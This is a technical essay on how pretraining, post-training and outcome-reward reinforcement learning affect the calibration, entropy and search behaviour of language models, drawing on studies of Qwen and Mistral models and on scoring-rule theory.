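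The researchers measured confidence from the models' answers rather than asking the models for a number. For each question, they gave the model five worked examples and collected 50 responses. They then grouped responses with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. For most of the mathematics, they extracted and compared the final answers, and elsewhere a separate language model did the grouping. The model's confidence is the share of responses in the largest group. If 35 of the 50 mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%. Calibration here means this confidence matches how often the largest group is correct. The measure ignores how the model divides the rest of its probability among the other answers.

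### Why pretraining should produce calibration

Suppose a model has 70% confidence on a class of questions but is right on only 60% of them. If we multiplied the probability of every response in the largest group by 0.64 and rescaled all the probabilities to add up to 1, its confidence would fall to 60% and its average log loss would fall by about 0.02 per question. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining should find such easy improvements. Their central theorem is that a model is perfectly calibrated on this measure exactly when no such adjustment, at any confidence level, would lower its loss. As in Kalai and colleagues' argument about thresholds, the slope of the loss equals the gap between confidence and accuracy.

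However, a language model writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely as a final answer, it has to change the probability of its first word. The adjustment multiplies each candidate token's probability by

1 + (m − 1) × g

and then rescales. Here m is the multiplier, 0.64 in the example, and g is the chance that the response will end in the largest group if the model writes that token next. If the response opens with "Paris", g is 1 and the factor is 0.64. If it opens with "Rome", g is 0 and the factor is 1. If it opens with "It's", which leaves the answer open, g is still 0.7 and the factor is 0.75. This is also the average factor, so after rescaling "It's" keeps its old probability, while "Paris" loses some and "Rome" gains some.

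The model can make this correction only if it can estimate g before writing the answer. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict calibration where a model can forecast the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, even if it does not know which answer is correct. The theorem on loss and calibration is rigorous, but the rest of the argument is less complete. It assumes that pretraining finds every easy improvement, which has partial theoretical support, and the result about tokens shows only that a network could represent the adjustment easily.

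They tested the condition with five Qwen2.5 base models on GSM8K, a dataset of primary-school word problems. They attached a small trainable add-on to each model, which learned to immediately produce the answers that the base model would eventually give. Models whose answers the add-on could predict well were also well calibrated. Both errors were large only for the chain-of-thought responses and the full-sentence responses of the smallest model.

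### Base models and post-trained models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on four datasets: GSM8K, OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics problems), TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They asked for answers as a short phrase or a full sentence, and on the mathematics problems also with a chain of thought. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. The calibration errors for three sizes of Qwen3 on the competition problems show the pattern. Calibration error here is a smoothed measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0 to 1.

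| Model and style of answer | 4 billion weights | 8 billion | 14 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base, short phrase | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, full sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Base, chain of thought | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Post-trained, short phrase | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Post-trained, full sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Post-trained, chain of thought | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

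The first two rows resemble the product and the digit of pi, because the models had to answer without working the problems out. Their answers varied about as much as their accuracy warranted. Across the base models that answered directly, Nakkiran and colleagues found no link between accuracy and calibration error. A small model can be as well calibrated as a large one if it spreads its answers more widely to match its lower accuracy.

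The errors near 0.95 are close to the maximum, which means the post-trained models gave almost the same answer every time and were almost always wrong. The test itself may explain part of this, because some models, especially Qwen, wrote out their reasoning even when the prompt asked for a short phrase, and the researchers excluded those longer responses. The full-sentence errors of about 0.5 are still large.

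Because post-training mixes several kinds of reward, these figures do not identify the cause. A closer comparison starts with the base model Mistral 7B, adds a second version trained further on example responses, and then a third made by training the second with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses. The second version, like the base model, was trained with log loss, and it stayed fairly well calibrated. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. This supports the view that moving from a proper score to another training objective damages calibration, but it does not test a 0/1 reward for correct answers, which DPO does not use.

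The prediction that a model will be calibrated also applies only to questions that resemble its training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions.

### Chain of thought without reinforcement learning

The third row of the table involves no reinforcement learning. The same base models that hedged accurately in a short phrase had errors of 0.20 to 0.23 when they wrote a chain of thought first. The chain is useful on difficult problems because a model usually can't predict its final answer until it has done the reasoning. For the same reason, the model can't make the small corrections that would keep its answers calibrated.

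But the base models were underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always correct, yet it often had only a modest lead. This can happen if each chain has a 60% chance of reaching the right answer and the mistaken chains scatter over many different numbers. Among 50 responses, the right answer is then almost certain to be the most common. Slips in individual chains keep the model's confidence at 60%, although its accuracy is close to 100%.

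*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) attributes the opposite error, overconfidence, to larger chain-of-thought budgets. But it measures confidence by the probabilities that models state in words, so both findings can be right. A model may state 95% confidence in each response and still change its answer between responses.

A model can therefore lose calibration even without reinforcement learning. This can happen to a base model trained only with log loss as soon as it reasons at length, and averaging its answers over several chains of thought would not be enough to restore calibration. Where the base model is underconfident, training that concentrates its answers could bring confidence closer to accuracy. With a chain of thought, the post-trained Qwen3 models in the table have smaller errors than their base models. Their training may have concentrated answers too much, though, since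 Nakkiran and colleagues found that post-trained models were generally overconfident when reasoning about these competition problems.

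## How training moves a model toward one answer

Expected outcome reward is highest when a model always gives its most probable answer. Training would reach that optimum if it ran forever, but real runs stop after hundreds or thousands of updates. How much the model still hedges at that point depends on how fast the updates change it and on whether anything limits the change.

### The update on a 60/40 question

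A language model computes a number, called a logit, for each option. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials to get probabilities. Raising option A's logit by 1 relative to option B's therefore multiplies the odds of A over B by e, about 2.72. Policy-gradient training changes the logits according to each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the model's average reward.

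Suppose the model answers A with probability q on a class of 60/40 questions. If A is correct, answering A has an advantage of 1 − q and answering B has an advantage of −q. The gap between them is 1, whatever q is. If B is correct, the gap is −1. In the simplest form of the update, each logit changes by its advantage, so the odds of A over B go up by a factor of e when A is correct and down by the same factor when B is correct. A is correct on 60% of the questions, so the log of the odds changes on average by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2:

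new odds = old odds × e^0.2

Starting from 60%, the probability of A reaches 80% after 5 average steps, 92% after 10 and 98.8% after 20. Each average step multiplies the odds of A by the same factor, however high they already are. Under the log score, A's logit would instead change by 0.6 − q, which is zero when q is 60% and negative when q is higher.

This multiplicative form belongs to the natural policy gradient, a version of the method that adjusts for how strongly each logit affects the probabilities. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also derives the plain version, in which each logit's change is multiplied by the answer's current probability. The log-odds then rise by only 0.4q(1 − q) per step, which is 0.096 at 60% and 0.004 at 99%, and the model needs about 220 steps to reach 98.8%. Language-model developers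 rarely use the natural version because it takes much more computation, though Cui and colleagues note that popular algorithms are also designed to limit how far each update moves the model. A real network also uses the same weights for every question, so the formulas predict the direction of the drift better than its speed.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) derive the same drift in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. An entropy bonus or a penalty for drifting from a reference model changes the objective and can stop the drift short of certainty, although they conclude that collapse onto a few outcomes is inevitable even with these terms. They propose dividing each reward by the current probability of the outcome. On the 60/40 class, the average change in A's logit then becomes 0.6 − q, the same as under the log score.

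In practice they combine this remedy with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. The remedy can't help there on a question with one correct answer, because all the correct responses in a group get the same multiplier, and GRPO cancels it when it divides by the group's standard deviation. The combination does help when several outcomes are acceptable. On a grid with four equally rewarded peaks, a model trained with ordinary GRPO put most of its probability on one peak, while one trained with the modified version covered all four.

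### A penalty for leaving the reference model

Developers can hold a model back by charging it for drifting from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The objective becomes

E[R(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the model's own responses. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't raise the total, so R(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must be the same for every response. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the short proof. Solving for π gives

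π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) identifies it with the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and traces its use in control theory to 2007.

For questions that the model can't tell apart, the average reward p_i replaces R(y). The best probability for answer i is therefore its reference probability times exp(p_i/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The results below start from a 60/40 reference.

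| β | Odds of A over B | Probability of A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.8 to 1 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 11 to 1 | 92% |
| 0.01 | 730 million to 1 | over 99.9999% |
| 0.001 | about 10^87 to 1 | practically 100% |

A penalty of strength β has the same effect here as stopping after 1/β average steps of the kind described above. Even β = 1 doesn't preserve the honest forecast, because the reference already reflected the evidence for A and the reward adds that evidence again.

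GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, and that a penalty of 0.001 effectively leaves one solution. They add that the penalty preserves the reference model's ratios between responses with equal rewards, so a correct solution that was nine times as likely as another stays nine times as likely. They correct this by raising the rewards of the rarer good solutions until all the good ones are equally probable. This produces variety, but when the evidence is 60/40, equal probabilities misrepresent it, as a committed answer does.

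Researchers disagree about how common the penalty now is. Sinha and colleagues write that most practical methods include one, but Cui and colleagues set it to zero and report that most recent work on reasoning does the same. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, removed it when comparing algorithms, following two openly documented recipes, DAPO and Oat-Zero. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, say that removing it is common practice. These are all research recipes, so they don't establish what the large commercial developers do.

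The penalty has had mixed results. Cui and colleagues found that it kept the model's spread of probability stable but lowered accuracy. Yue and colleagues tried a strength of 0.001, which left single-attempt accuracy about the same but lowered the success rate over 128 attempts. The formula predicts almost no protection at that strength, but it doesn't explain why the success rate fell.

### Entropy collapse

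Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability. With natural logarithms, it is 0.67 for a 60/40 split, 0.06 for a 99/1 split and 0 for complete certainty. Researchers usually average it over all the tokens in a response, which mixes uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about wording.

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, on mathematics and programming problems. Without a reference penalty or an entropy bonus, entropy fell almost to zero over 2,400 updates. The first 200 updates accounted for 73% of the fall and 76% of the gain in accuracy. The relationship between accuracy R and entropy H fitted a simple curve,

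R = −a e^H + b

where a and b depend on the model and the data. The curve puts a ceiling of b − a on accuracy, which the model reaches when it has no entropy left.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always lower entropy. If a model gives A a probability of only 30% on the 60/40 class, rewarding A raises entropy until the model reaches an even split, then lowers it. Entropy falls when the responses a model already favours also earn the higher rewards. Cui and colleagues found that this association between probability and reward stayed positive throughout training and was stronger on easier problems. The models were already leaning toward correct answers, so much of the early fall in entropy looks like useful learning.

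Accuracy can improve without a lasting loss of entropy, although the fitted curve might suggest otherwise. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a bonus that switched on whenever entropy dropped below its level before training. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, kept rising and overtook that of a model trained without the bonus. The result comes from one model of modest size.

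The collapse is caused partly by the reward and partly by clipping, in which common algorithms ignore a token's update once its probability has changed by more than a set proportion. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that clipping lowers entropy when it limits increases in probability and raises entropy when it limits decreases. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, raising the limit on increases from 20% to 28% prevented the collapse. Runs of ordinary length with the same 0/1 reward can therefore end with very different amounts of entropy.

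A fixed entropy bonus is difficult to tune. In Cui and colleagues' tests, coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 did little, and 0.01 made entropy explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable but gave no advantage in accuracy. They then measured how much each token contributed to the fall in entropy. At the first update of a 7-billion-weight model, the top 0.02% of tokens scored 5.65 on their measure, against an average of 0.003. Of their remedies, Clip-Cov skips the updates for some of these tokens, and KL-Cov penalises large changes to them.

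verl's *Recipe* (2025), the method's page in the documentation of an open training library, gives the benchmark results. With KL-Cov, average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-weight model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-weight one. Entropy was more than ten times higher than in ordinary training once the latter had levelled off.

Later results are less consistent. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, reports that a general entropy bonus had no stable setting but Clip-Cov kept entropy within a band. But in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a 7-billion-weight model trained with Clip-Cov saw its score on a mathematics test fall from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 updates, as its responses reached the length limit without giving an answer. Another method drove entropy almost to zero early on, yet the model still finished at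 71.0%, so entropy alone is a poor guide to whether training is going well.

Entropy is also a poor guide to calibration. It falls when a model learns to work out the digits of a product, but it also falls when a model becomes overconfident by moving from a justified 60/40 split to 99/1 without learning anything new. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy.

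### When base models overtake trained ones

Yue and colleagues gave models many attempts at each problem to look for answers that training had made rarer. They compared the pass@k of base models with that of versions trained on outcome rewards, using the same prompts for both. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. During one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt, while the success rate over 256 attempts fell.

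Both changes can come from the same shift in probability. Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving one problem from 50% to 90% and lowers its chance on another from 2% to 0.1%. Average single-attempt accuracy rises from 26% to 45%. Over 128 attempts, the model is still almost certain to solve the easier problem at least once, but its chance of solving the harder one drops from 92% to 12%. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in their accuracy counts, where training increased both the number of problems solved nearly 100% of the time and the number never solved.

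How much the lost 2% matters for a predictor depends on the scoring rule. On the harder problem, the log loss for the correct answer rises from 3.9 to 6.9, while the Brier score barely changes if the other probabilities stay small. Losing rare correct answers therefore shows up in the log score but barely affects single-attempt accuracy.

A general sharpening of the output only partly explains why the trained model falls behind the base model over many attempts. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which spreads probability more evenly over tokens, until its entropy matched the base model's. The trained model improved slightly but still trailed the base model, so random variation in wording had not restored the lost routes to an answer.

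They conclude that the outcome training of the time mostly made existing reasoning easier to sample and added no fundamentally new reasoning. Distilled models, which are trained on a stronger model's reasoning, did solve more problems than the base model when both had many attempts. But the stronger model supplied new material, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

### Lucky guesses and sound reasoning

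A model given many attempts at a problem may reach the correct answer by luck. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the correct answer to a given problem about 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought were correct. Another language model checked each chain several times, and the researchers read some of the disputed cases.

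They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on outcome rewards using the DAPO recipe. When they checked only the answers, the base model again caught up. When they also checked the reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was wider on the 2025 problems, which the base model could not have seen in pretraining.

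Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME 2024 problems that each model solved. Setting aside one ambiguous case, they found at least one sound chain of reasoning for five of the base model's six problems and four of the trained model's six. The sample is too small to contradict Wen and colleagues' result, but it shows that some of the base model's rare correct answers came from sound reasoning.

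Checking the reasoning doesn't overturn every comparison, either. On Minerva, where Yue and colleagues reported the 9-point gap, Wen and colleagues found no improvement from training. They suggest that the training problems, which all had whole-number answers, were too different from Minerva's physics problems and free-form answers. On programming problems, where tests make guessing difficult, they found that outcome training improved a distilled 7-billion-weight model's results when it had many attempts at each problem. Yue and colleagues had found the reverse with other programming models. Lucky guesses can't explain much of that disagreement, so it probably reflects differences in the models and training recipes.

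Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding answers can improve reasoning. They assume that sound chains of reasoning reach the correct answer more often than flawed ones. Suppose half the chains are sound, and that 90% of the sound chains and 20% of the flawed ones reach the correct answer. The average reward is 0.55, so before GRPO's rescaling, sound chains have an average advantage of +0.35 and flawed chains −0.35. Training therefore makes sound chains more common, even though the grader checks only the final answer.

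However, a flawed chain that reaches the correct answer still earns the full reward. After 400 updates, the model answered many training questions correctly almost every time, but for the median such question, only about 70% of its correct answers had sound reasoning. When every answer to a question was correct, the advantages were zero, so training could not remove the remaining flaws.

Reasoning better and hedging honestly are separate skills. A model that can't solve a problem and spreads its answers honestly will occasionally guess correctly. If training replaces those guesses with a sound solution, the model has learned something, but if it replaces them with one confident wrong answer, the model no longer expresses its ignorance accurately. Wen and colleagues' measure can detect the first change, but it gives zero to both a scattered set of wrong answers and one wrong answer repeated.

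The effect is less certain at larger scale. Wen and colleagues note that the high cost of this training has limited most studies to models with 32 billion weights or fewer, far below the size of the leading systems. Their result weakens the claim that outcome training can't extend a model's reasoning, but it does not measure confidence.

### Comparing confidence with accuracy

Jin and colleagues compared the probabilities that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave to the tokens of its correct and incorrect responses. Before training, it usually gave higher probabilities to the correct ones. After GRPO, both sets of probabilities were higher and the gap between them was smaller. A negative entropy bonus, which encouraged the model to concentrate its probability on fewer options, strengthened this effect, and a positive bonus weakened it. Because the researchers deliberately varied the bonus, this is good evidence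 that concentration makes a response's probability less useful for spotting errors. It is weaker evidence of miscalibration, since the probability of a long text isn't the probability that its final answer is correct.

Yaldiz and colleagues measured calibration directly on tasks with a fixed set of options. They fine-tuned three Qwen3 models in two ways, using 500 examples per task. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model with log loss to give the correct option immediately. Outcome training let the model reason first and then rewarded a correct choice. They took confidence to be the probability the model gave the token that stated its choice. The table gives results in percent for CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

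| Model | Accuracy, 1.7 billion weights | Calibration error | Accuracy, 8 billion weights | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 67.5 | 29.9 | 80.5 | 16.8 |
| Supervised | 68.6 | 7.4 | 81.3 | 6.0 |
| Outcome reward | 73.7 | 24.4 | 83.8 | 14.8 |

Outcome training produced higher accuracy than supervised training but worse calibration. The supervised models were also better calibrated on a content-moderation task and on two datasets that the models had not trained on. But the starting models were already extremely overconfident, so outcome training did not create the overconfidence. For the smaller model, accuracy and calibration error add up to about 97% before outcome training and 98% after it. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, these sums equal its average confidence, which means that confidence hardly changed and calibration error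 fell because accuracy rose.

The comparison also changes two things at once, because only the outcome-trained model reasons before answering. When Yaldiz and colleagues replaced a model's chain of thought with one that supported a different option, the model switched its choice in 92% to 100% of cases, still with a probability close to 1. The final token therefore mostly reflects the chain's conclusion, and any remaining uncertainty would appear in how often different chains reach different conclusions, which Nakkiran and colleagues measured by sampling. A model could be nearly certain of its choice at the end of every chain and still be well calibrated across chains.

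Yaldiz and colleagues' remedy adds a log loss on the final token. When the model chooses correctly, the loss trains it toward full confidence in that choice, and when it chooses wrongly, toward equal probabilities for all the options. The larger model's calibration error on CommonsenseQA fell from 14.8% to 10.6%, and its accuracy fell by 1.4 points. These targets still leave some overconfidence. If there are two options and the model chooses correctly 60% of the time, the average target for its choice is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, so the probability it gives that choice should settle at 80% rather than 60%.

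## When further computation pays under each reward

Training can push a model toward one answer without changing how long it works before answering. Whether an outcome reward also favours longer work depends on how much the extra work is expected to raise the score. Howard developed a theory of the value of information in 1966. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014), Matheson and I. J. Good independently applied the same idea to computation in 1968. Good wanted to use it to control search in chess.

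Let p be the model's belief before a piece of work and p′ its belief afterwards. Let G(p) be the highest expected score available to a model with belief p. Then

value of computation = E[G(p′)] − G(p)

For the outcome reward, G(p) is the largest p_i. For the Brier score it is Σ p_i², and for the log score it is Σ p_i log p_i, which is minus the entropy. The expectation is taken over the possible results of the further computation. If the model follows Bayes' rule, the possible values of p′ average out to p, because a model that expects to end up at 70% should already believe 70%. All three versions of G are convex, so the value is never negative. The formula does not subtract anything for the compute used.

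### What three pieces of work are worth

The table gives the value of three pieces of work on a question with two possible answers.

| Work | Outcome reward | Brier score | Log score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From even odds, find the answer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| From even odds, run a weak check that moves the belief to 60/40 one way or the other | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| From 60% on A, run a check that moves A to 75% (one time in four) or 55% (three times in four) | 0 | 0.015 | 0.016 |

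The check in the last row adds no outcome reward because the model answers A whatever the result. It is right 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.55 = 60% of the time, with or without the check. Under the Brier score, the best expected score is 0.625 at a belief of 75% and 0.505 at 55%. Their weighted average is 0.535, compared with 0.52 without the check.

De Lara and Gossner (2019) prove in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* that information is worthless exactly when some action that was best beforehand remains best whatever the information turns out to be. They also prove that the value of information grows in proportion to how far the belief moves when the information breaks a tie between actions, and with the square of that distance when the best action changes smoothly with the belief, as the best report does under the Brier and log scores. A shift of d from even odds therefore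 gains d under the outcome reward and 2d² under the Brier score. For a shift of one percentage point, the gains are 0.01 and 0.0002.

The rewards also differ in how they weight decision thresholds. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) sets out a classical result that every proper score can be built from simple ones, each of which depends only on which side of a threshold the forecast falls. On a two-answer question, the outcome reward has a single threshold at 50%. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, as Flores, Schiff and colleagues explain in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025). The log score gives a threshold c the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), which is 4 at 50% and about 101 at 99%. The check on the 60% answer can't help someone who only has to pick the likelier answer, but it would help someone who acts on A only if A is at least 65% likely.

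The extra weight near certainty affects how much a model gains from double-checking. Suppose a model is 99% sure of A and could settle the question with more computation. Doing so would raise its expected reward by 0.01 under the outcome reward, 0.02 under the Brier score and 0.056 under the log score. A model with an outcome reward therefore gains the least from verifying an answer to which it already assigns high probability.

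### Work done by a model that still hedges

The outcome column in the table applies to a model that always gives its likelier answer. A model that samples answers in proportion to its beliefs earns Σ p_i² on average, the same as an honest forecaster under the Brier score. If it still samples this way after the further computation, its gains under the outcome reward are those in the Brier column.

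As training moves such a model toward committed answers, the value of the weak check at even odds rises from 0.02 to 0.10, while the value of the check on the 60% answer falls from 0.015 to zero.

### Prices and units

If the reward has no penalty for tokens, a check is worth running whenever it raises the expected score. With a penalty, the gain must also exceed the penalty, so the decision depends on the scale of the score, which is arbitrary. Suppose the penalty for a check is 0.018. Under the Brier score, the weak check at even odds is worth running and the check on the 60% answer is not. If the developer doubles the Brier score but keeps the same penalty, both checks are worth running, although the honest report does not change.

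A fair comparison therefore needs a common scale. One option is to scale each reward so that finding the answer from even odds gains 0.5. The log score's other two gains then shrink to about 0.015 and 0.012. Another is to require every reward value to lie between 0 and 1. The Brier score runs from −1 to 1, so this halves all its gains, and finding the answer gains 0.25. The log score has no lower limit, so it can't meet this requirement. On either scale, the outcome reward gives the largest gain of any reward for the weak check and none for the check on the 60% answer, but the ratios between the rewards' gains change.

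A per-token penalty also limits how long it makes sense to search. Hay and colleagues study a decision-maker who loses c in reward for each step and finally takes the action with the highest expected value. This matches an outcome reward with a per-token penalty. They prove that the best plan's average number of steps is at most the value of perfect information divided by c, which under the outcome reward is (1 − largest p_i)/c. With a penalty of 0.001 per step, the limit is 500 steps from even odds, 400 from 60% and 10 from 99%. This limit applies only to the average. A single run can in principle go on for any length of time, because whenever the evidence cancels out and the odds return to even, there is as much reason to continue as there was the last time they were even.

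A step that gains nothing alone can still be worth taking as part of a longer search. If a model assigns A a 60% probability, a first check might move that to 70% or 50% with equal chances. A would still be a best answer in both cases, so the check alone gains no outcome reward. But if the probability falls to 50%, a second check could move it to 60% or 40%, which gains 0.10. The two-step plan gains 0.05 and takes 1.5 checks on average, so it is worth following if each check reduces the reward by less than about 0.033. A planner that looks only one step ahead would never start. Hay and colleagues note that such planners tend to stop too early, because changing a decision often takes more than one computation. For this reason, *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation to include the best continuation.

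In 1984, Radner and Stiglitz described a related pattern in economics, where the first small amount of information may have no marginal value. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) shows that the pattern depends on how one measures the amount of information, and that it disappears under a natural measure. When a chain of thought is priced by the token, the relevant measure is its length, and the first few hundred tokens may well add no value.

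### Paying forecasters to find things out

The strongest theoretical support for the idea that outcome rewards favour search comes from economists and computer scientists who asked which scoring rule gives a forecaster the most reason to do research that takes effort. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) considers a forecaster who chooses whether to make an effort to learn something, and a rule whose scores must lie between 0 and 1. When the forecaster starts at even odds on a yes/no question, no such rule gives a larger gain from the effort than the outcome reward, whatever the research might reveal.

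*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives an example of an analyst who starts at even odds on whether a project will succeed. Research would move the analyst's estimate to 75% or 25%. This would raise the expected score by 0.25 under a 0/1 rule and by 0.0625 under a Brier score on the same scale. But the 0/1 rule gives the analyst no reason to report anything beyond which outcome is more likely.

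The best rule depends on the forecaster's starting belief. Li and colleagues show that the graph of the rule's best expected score is a V with its point at that belief, while the outcome reward's V has its point at 50%. For the model that gives A a 60% probability, a suitable rule would give a reward of 1 for a correct B and two-thirds for a correct A. Before the check, both answers have an expected reward of 0.4. If the check raises the probability of A to 75%, the model would answer A, with an expected reward of 0.50. If the check lowers it to 55%, the model would answer B, with an expected reward of 0.45. The average, weighted by the probability of each result, is 0.4625, so the check adds 0.0625 under this rule and nothing under the outcome reward. To use such a rule, a developer would have to know the model's starting belief on every question.

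If the developer doesn't know it, the Brier score is a safer choice. Li and colleagues prove that if the best tailored rule would give a gain of g, the Brier score on the 0-to-1 scale gives at least g². For the weak check at even odds, g is 0.10 and the Brier gain is exactly 0.01. Although this gain is small, no fixed rule can guarantee more than a constant multiple of g². The outcome reward has no such guarantee, because its gain can be zero.

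Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, reach similar conclusions when they limit the forecaster's expected score instead of each payment. With three equally likely answers, however, their best rule is equivalent to paying the forecaster for naming an answer that turns out to be wrong, and so differs from the outcome reward. Ruling out one of the three answers then gains the forecaster as much as finding the right one, whereas under the outcome reward it gains only a quarter as much.

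They also study forecasters who refine a belief through many small pieces of evidence. If the evidence could arrive whatever the current belief, the Brier score is best among smooth scores because its curvature is the same at every belief. If the evidence consists of repeated flips of a biased coin, the log score is best. One more flip moves the belief less when it is near 0 or 1, and the log score compensates by curving more sharply there.

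### Flips of a coin

Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg also use the coin, in work that forms a chapter of Neyman's thesis. Tomorrow someone will flip a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely at the start. Today the forecaster can flip the same coin as often as they like, with c deducted from their reward for each flip. Neyman scales the scores so that a forecaster who knows nothing gets 0 and one who knows the bias exactly gets 1 on average.

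After n flips, another flip moves the belief by roughly 1/n, so its expected gain shrinks roughly as 1/n². The forecaster stops when the gain falls below c. For a coin that lands heads with probability p, this happens after about

√(p(1 − p) G″(p) / 2c) flips

where G″ measures how sharply the curve of best expected scores bends. At a cost of 0.0001 per flip, the log score makes about 161 flips worthwhile, whatever the bias. The Brier score makes about 173 worthwhile for a fair coin, 104 for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and 34 for one that does so 99% of the time.

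The chapter uses this to define an "incentivization index", which predicts the forecaster's remaining error when the cost per flip is small. For squared error, the index is the average of √(x(1 − x)/G″(x)) over all biases x, and lower is better. It is about 0.073 for the log score and 0.080 for the Brier score, so a forecaster rewarded with the log score has about 9% less squared error. The ranking depends on which errors matter, and the Brier score is close to optimal when the aim is mainly to avoid very large errors.

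The index doesn't cover the outcome reward, because it requires a curve that bends everywhere and the outcome reward's curve is a V with straight sides. The example still shows that the outcome reward treats close and lopsided questions very differently. Suppose the forecaster only has to call heads or tails, and has seen nine heads and one tail. The chance that the coin really favours tails is only about 0.6%, and knowing the bias exactly would gain the forecaster about 0.0023 on the chapter's scale. If 0.0001 is deducted for each flip, Hay and colleagues' bound implies that the forecaster should make no more than 23 further flips on average, compared with a total of about 104 under the Brier score for a coin with a 90% bias.

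After 50 heads and 50 tails, the comparison reverses, and the next flip is worth 0.019 under the outcome reward and 0.0003 under the Brier score. The outcome reward makes effort most valuable when the answers are nearly tied, and gives little reason to continue once one has a clear lead.

### When length is free

Many training runs don't penalize token use, up to some maximum length. Further computation is then worthwhile if it raises expected reward at all. Under a strictly proper score, this includes any computation that might change the model's belief, because the curve of expected score against belief has no straight stretches, while under the outcome reward it includes only computation that might change the answer.

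Any computation that might change the best answer might also change the belief. So if tokens aren't penalised, all computation that raises the expected outcome reward also raises the expected reward under the Brier and log scores. Some computation, such as the check on the 60% answer, raises the expected reward only under those two scores. If longer search means using every opportunity to learn something relevant, a strictly proper score favours it at least as much as an outcome reward does.

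The outcome reward also gives the model no reason to stop, because once its answer can't change, further tokens don't affect the expected reward. How long it continues then depends on other things, such as its pretraining and the details of the training algorithm.

### From a forecaster to a trained network

The economic models assume a forecaster who knows what the research might reveal and plans accordingly, but a network in training doesn't need this knowledge. If some of its responses include useful work and others skip it, those that include it receive more reward on average, and the difference is the value of computation. Training then makes responses that include the work more likely, so the models are right about the direction in which training pushes the network.

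But training can reinforce only what the model already does. Suppose a model usually answers at once, and those answers are right 60% of the time. In 1% of responses, it writes out a longer solution, which is always right. The longer solution raises the expected reward by 0.4, but only about 15% of groups of 16 responses contain one. In the plain form of the policy gradient, the preference for the longer solution also grows about 25 times more slowly at a probability of 1% than it would at 50%. If the model never wrote the longer solution, this potential gain would have no effect on training.

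Long searches make this problem worse. Suppose a problem needs ten steps in a row, the model takes each one correctly half the time, and no other route reaches the answer. On average, one response in 1,024 contains a full solution, and fewer than 2% of groups of 16 include one. The model learns nothing from the other groups. The value of the computation may be close to 1 for someone who knew which steps to take, but the model is rarely rewarded for trying.

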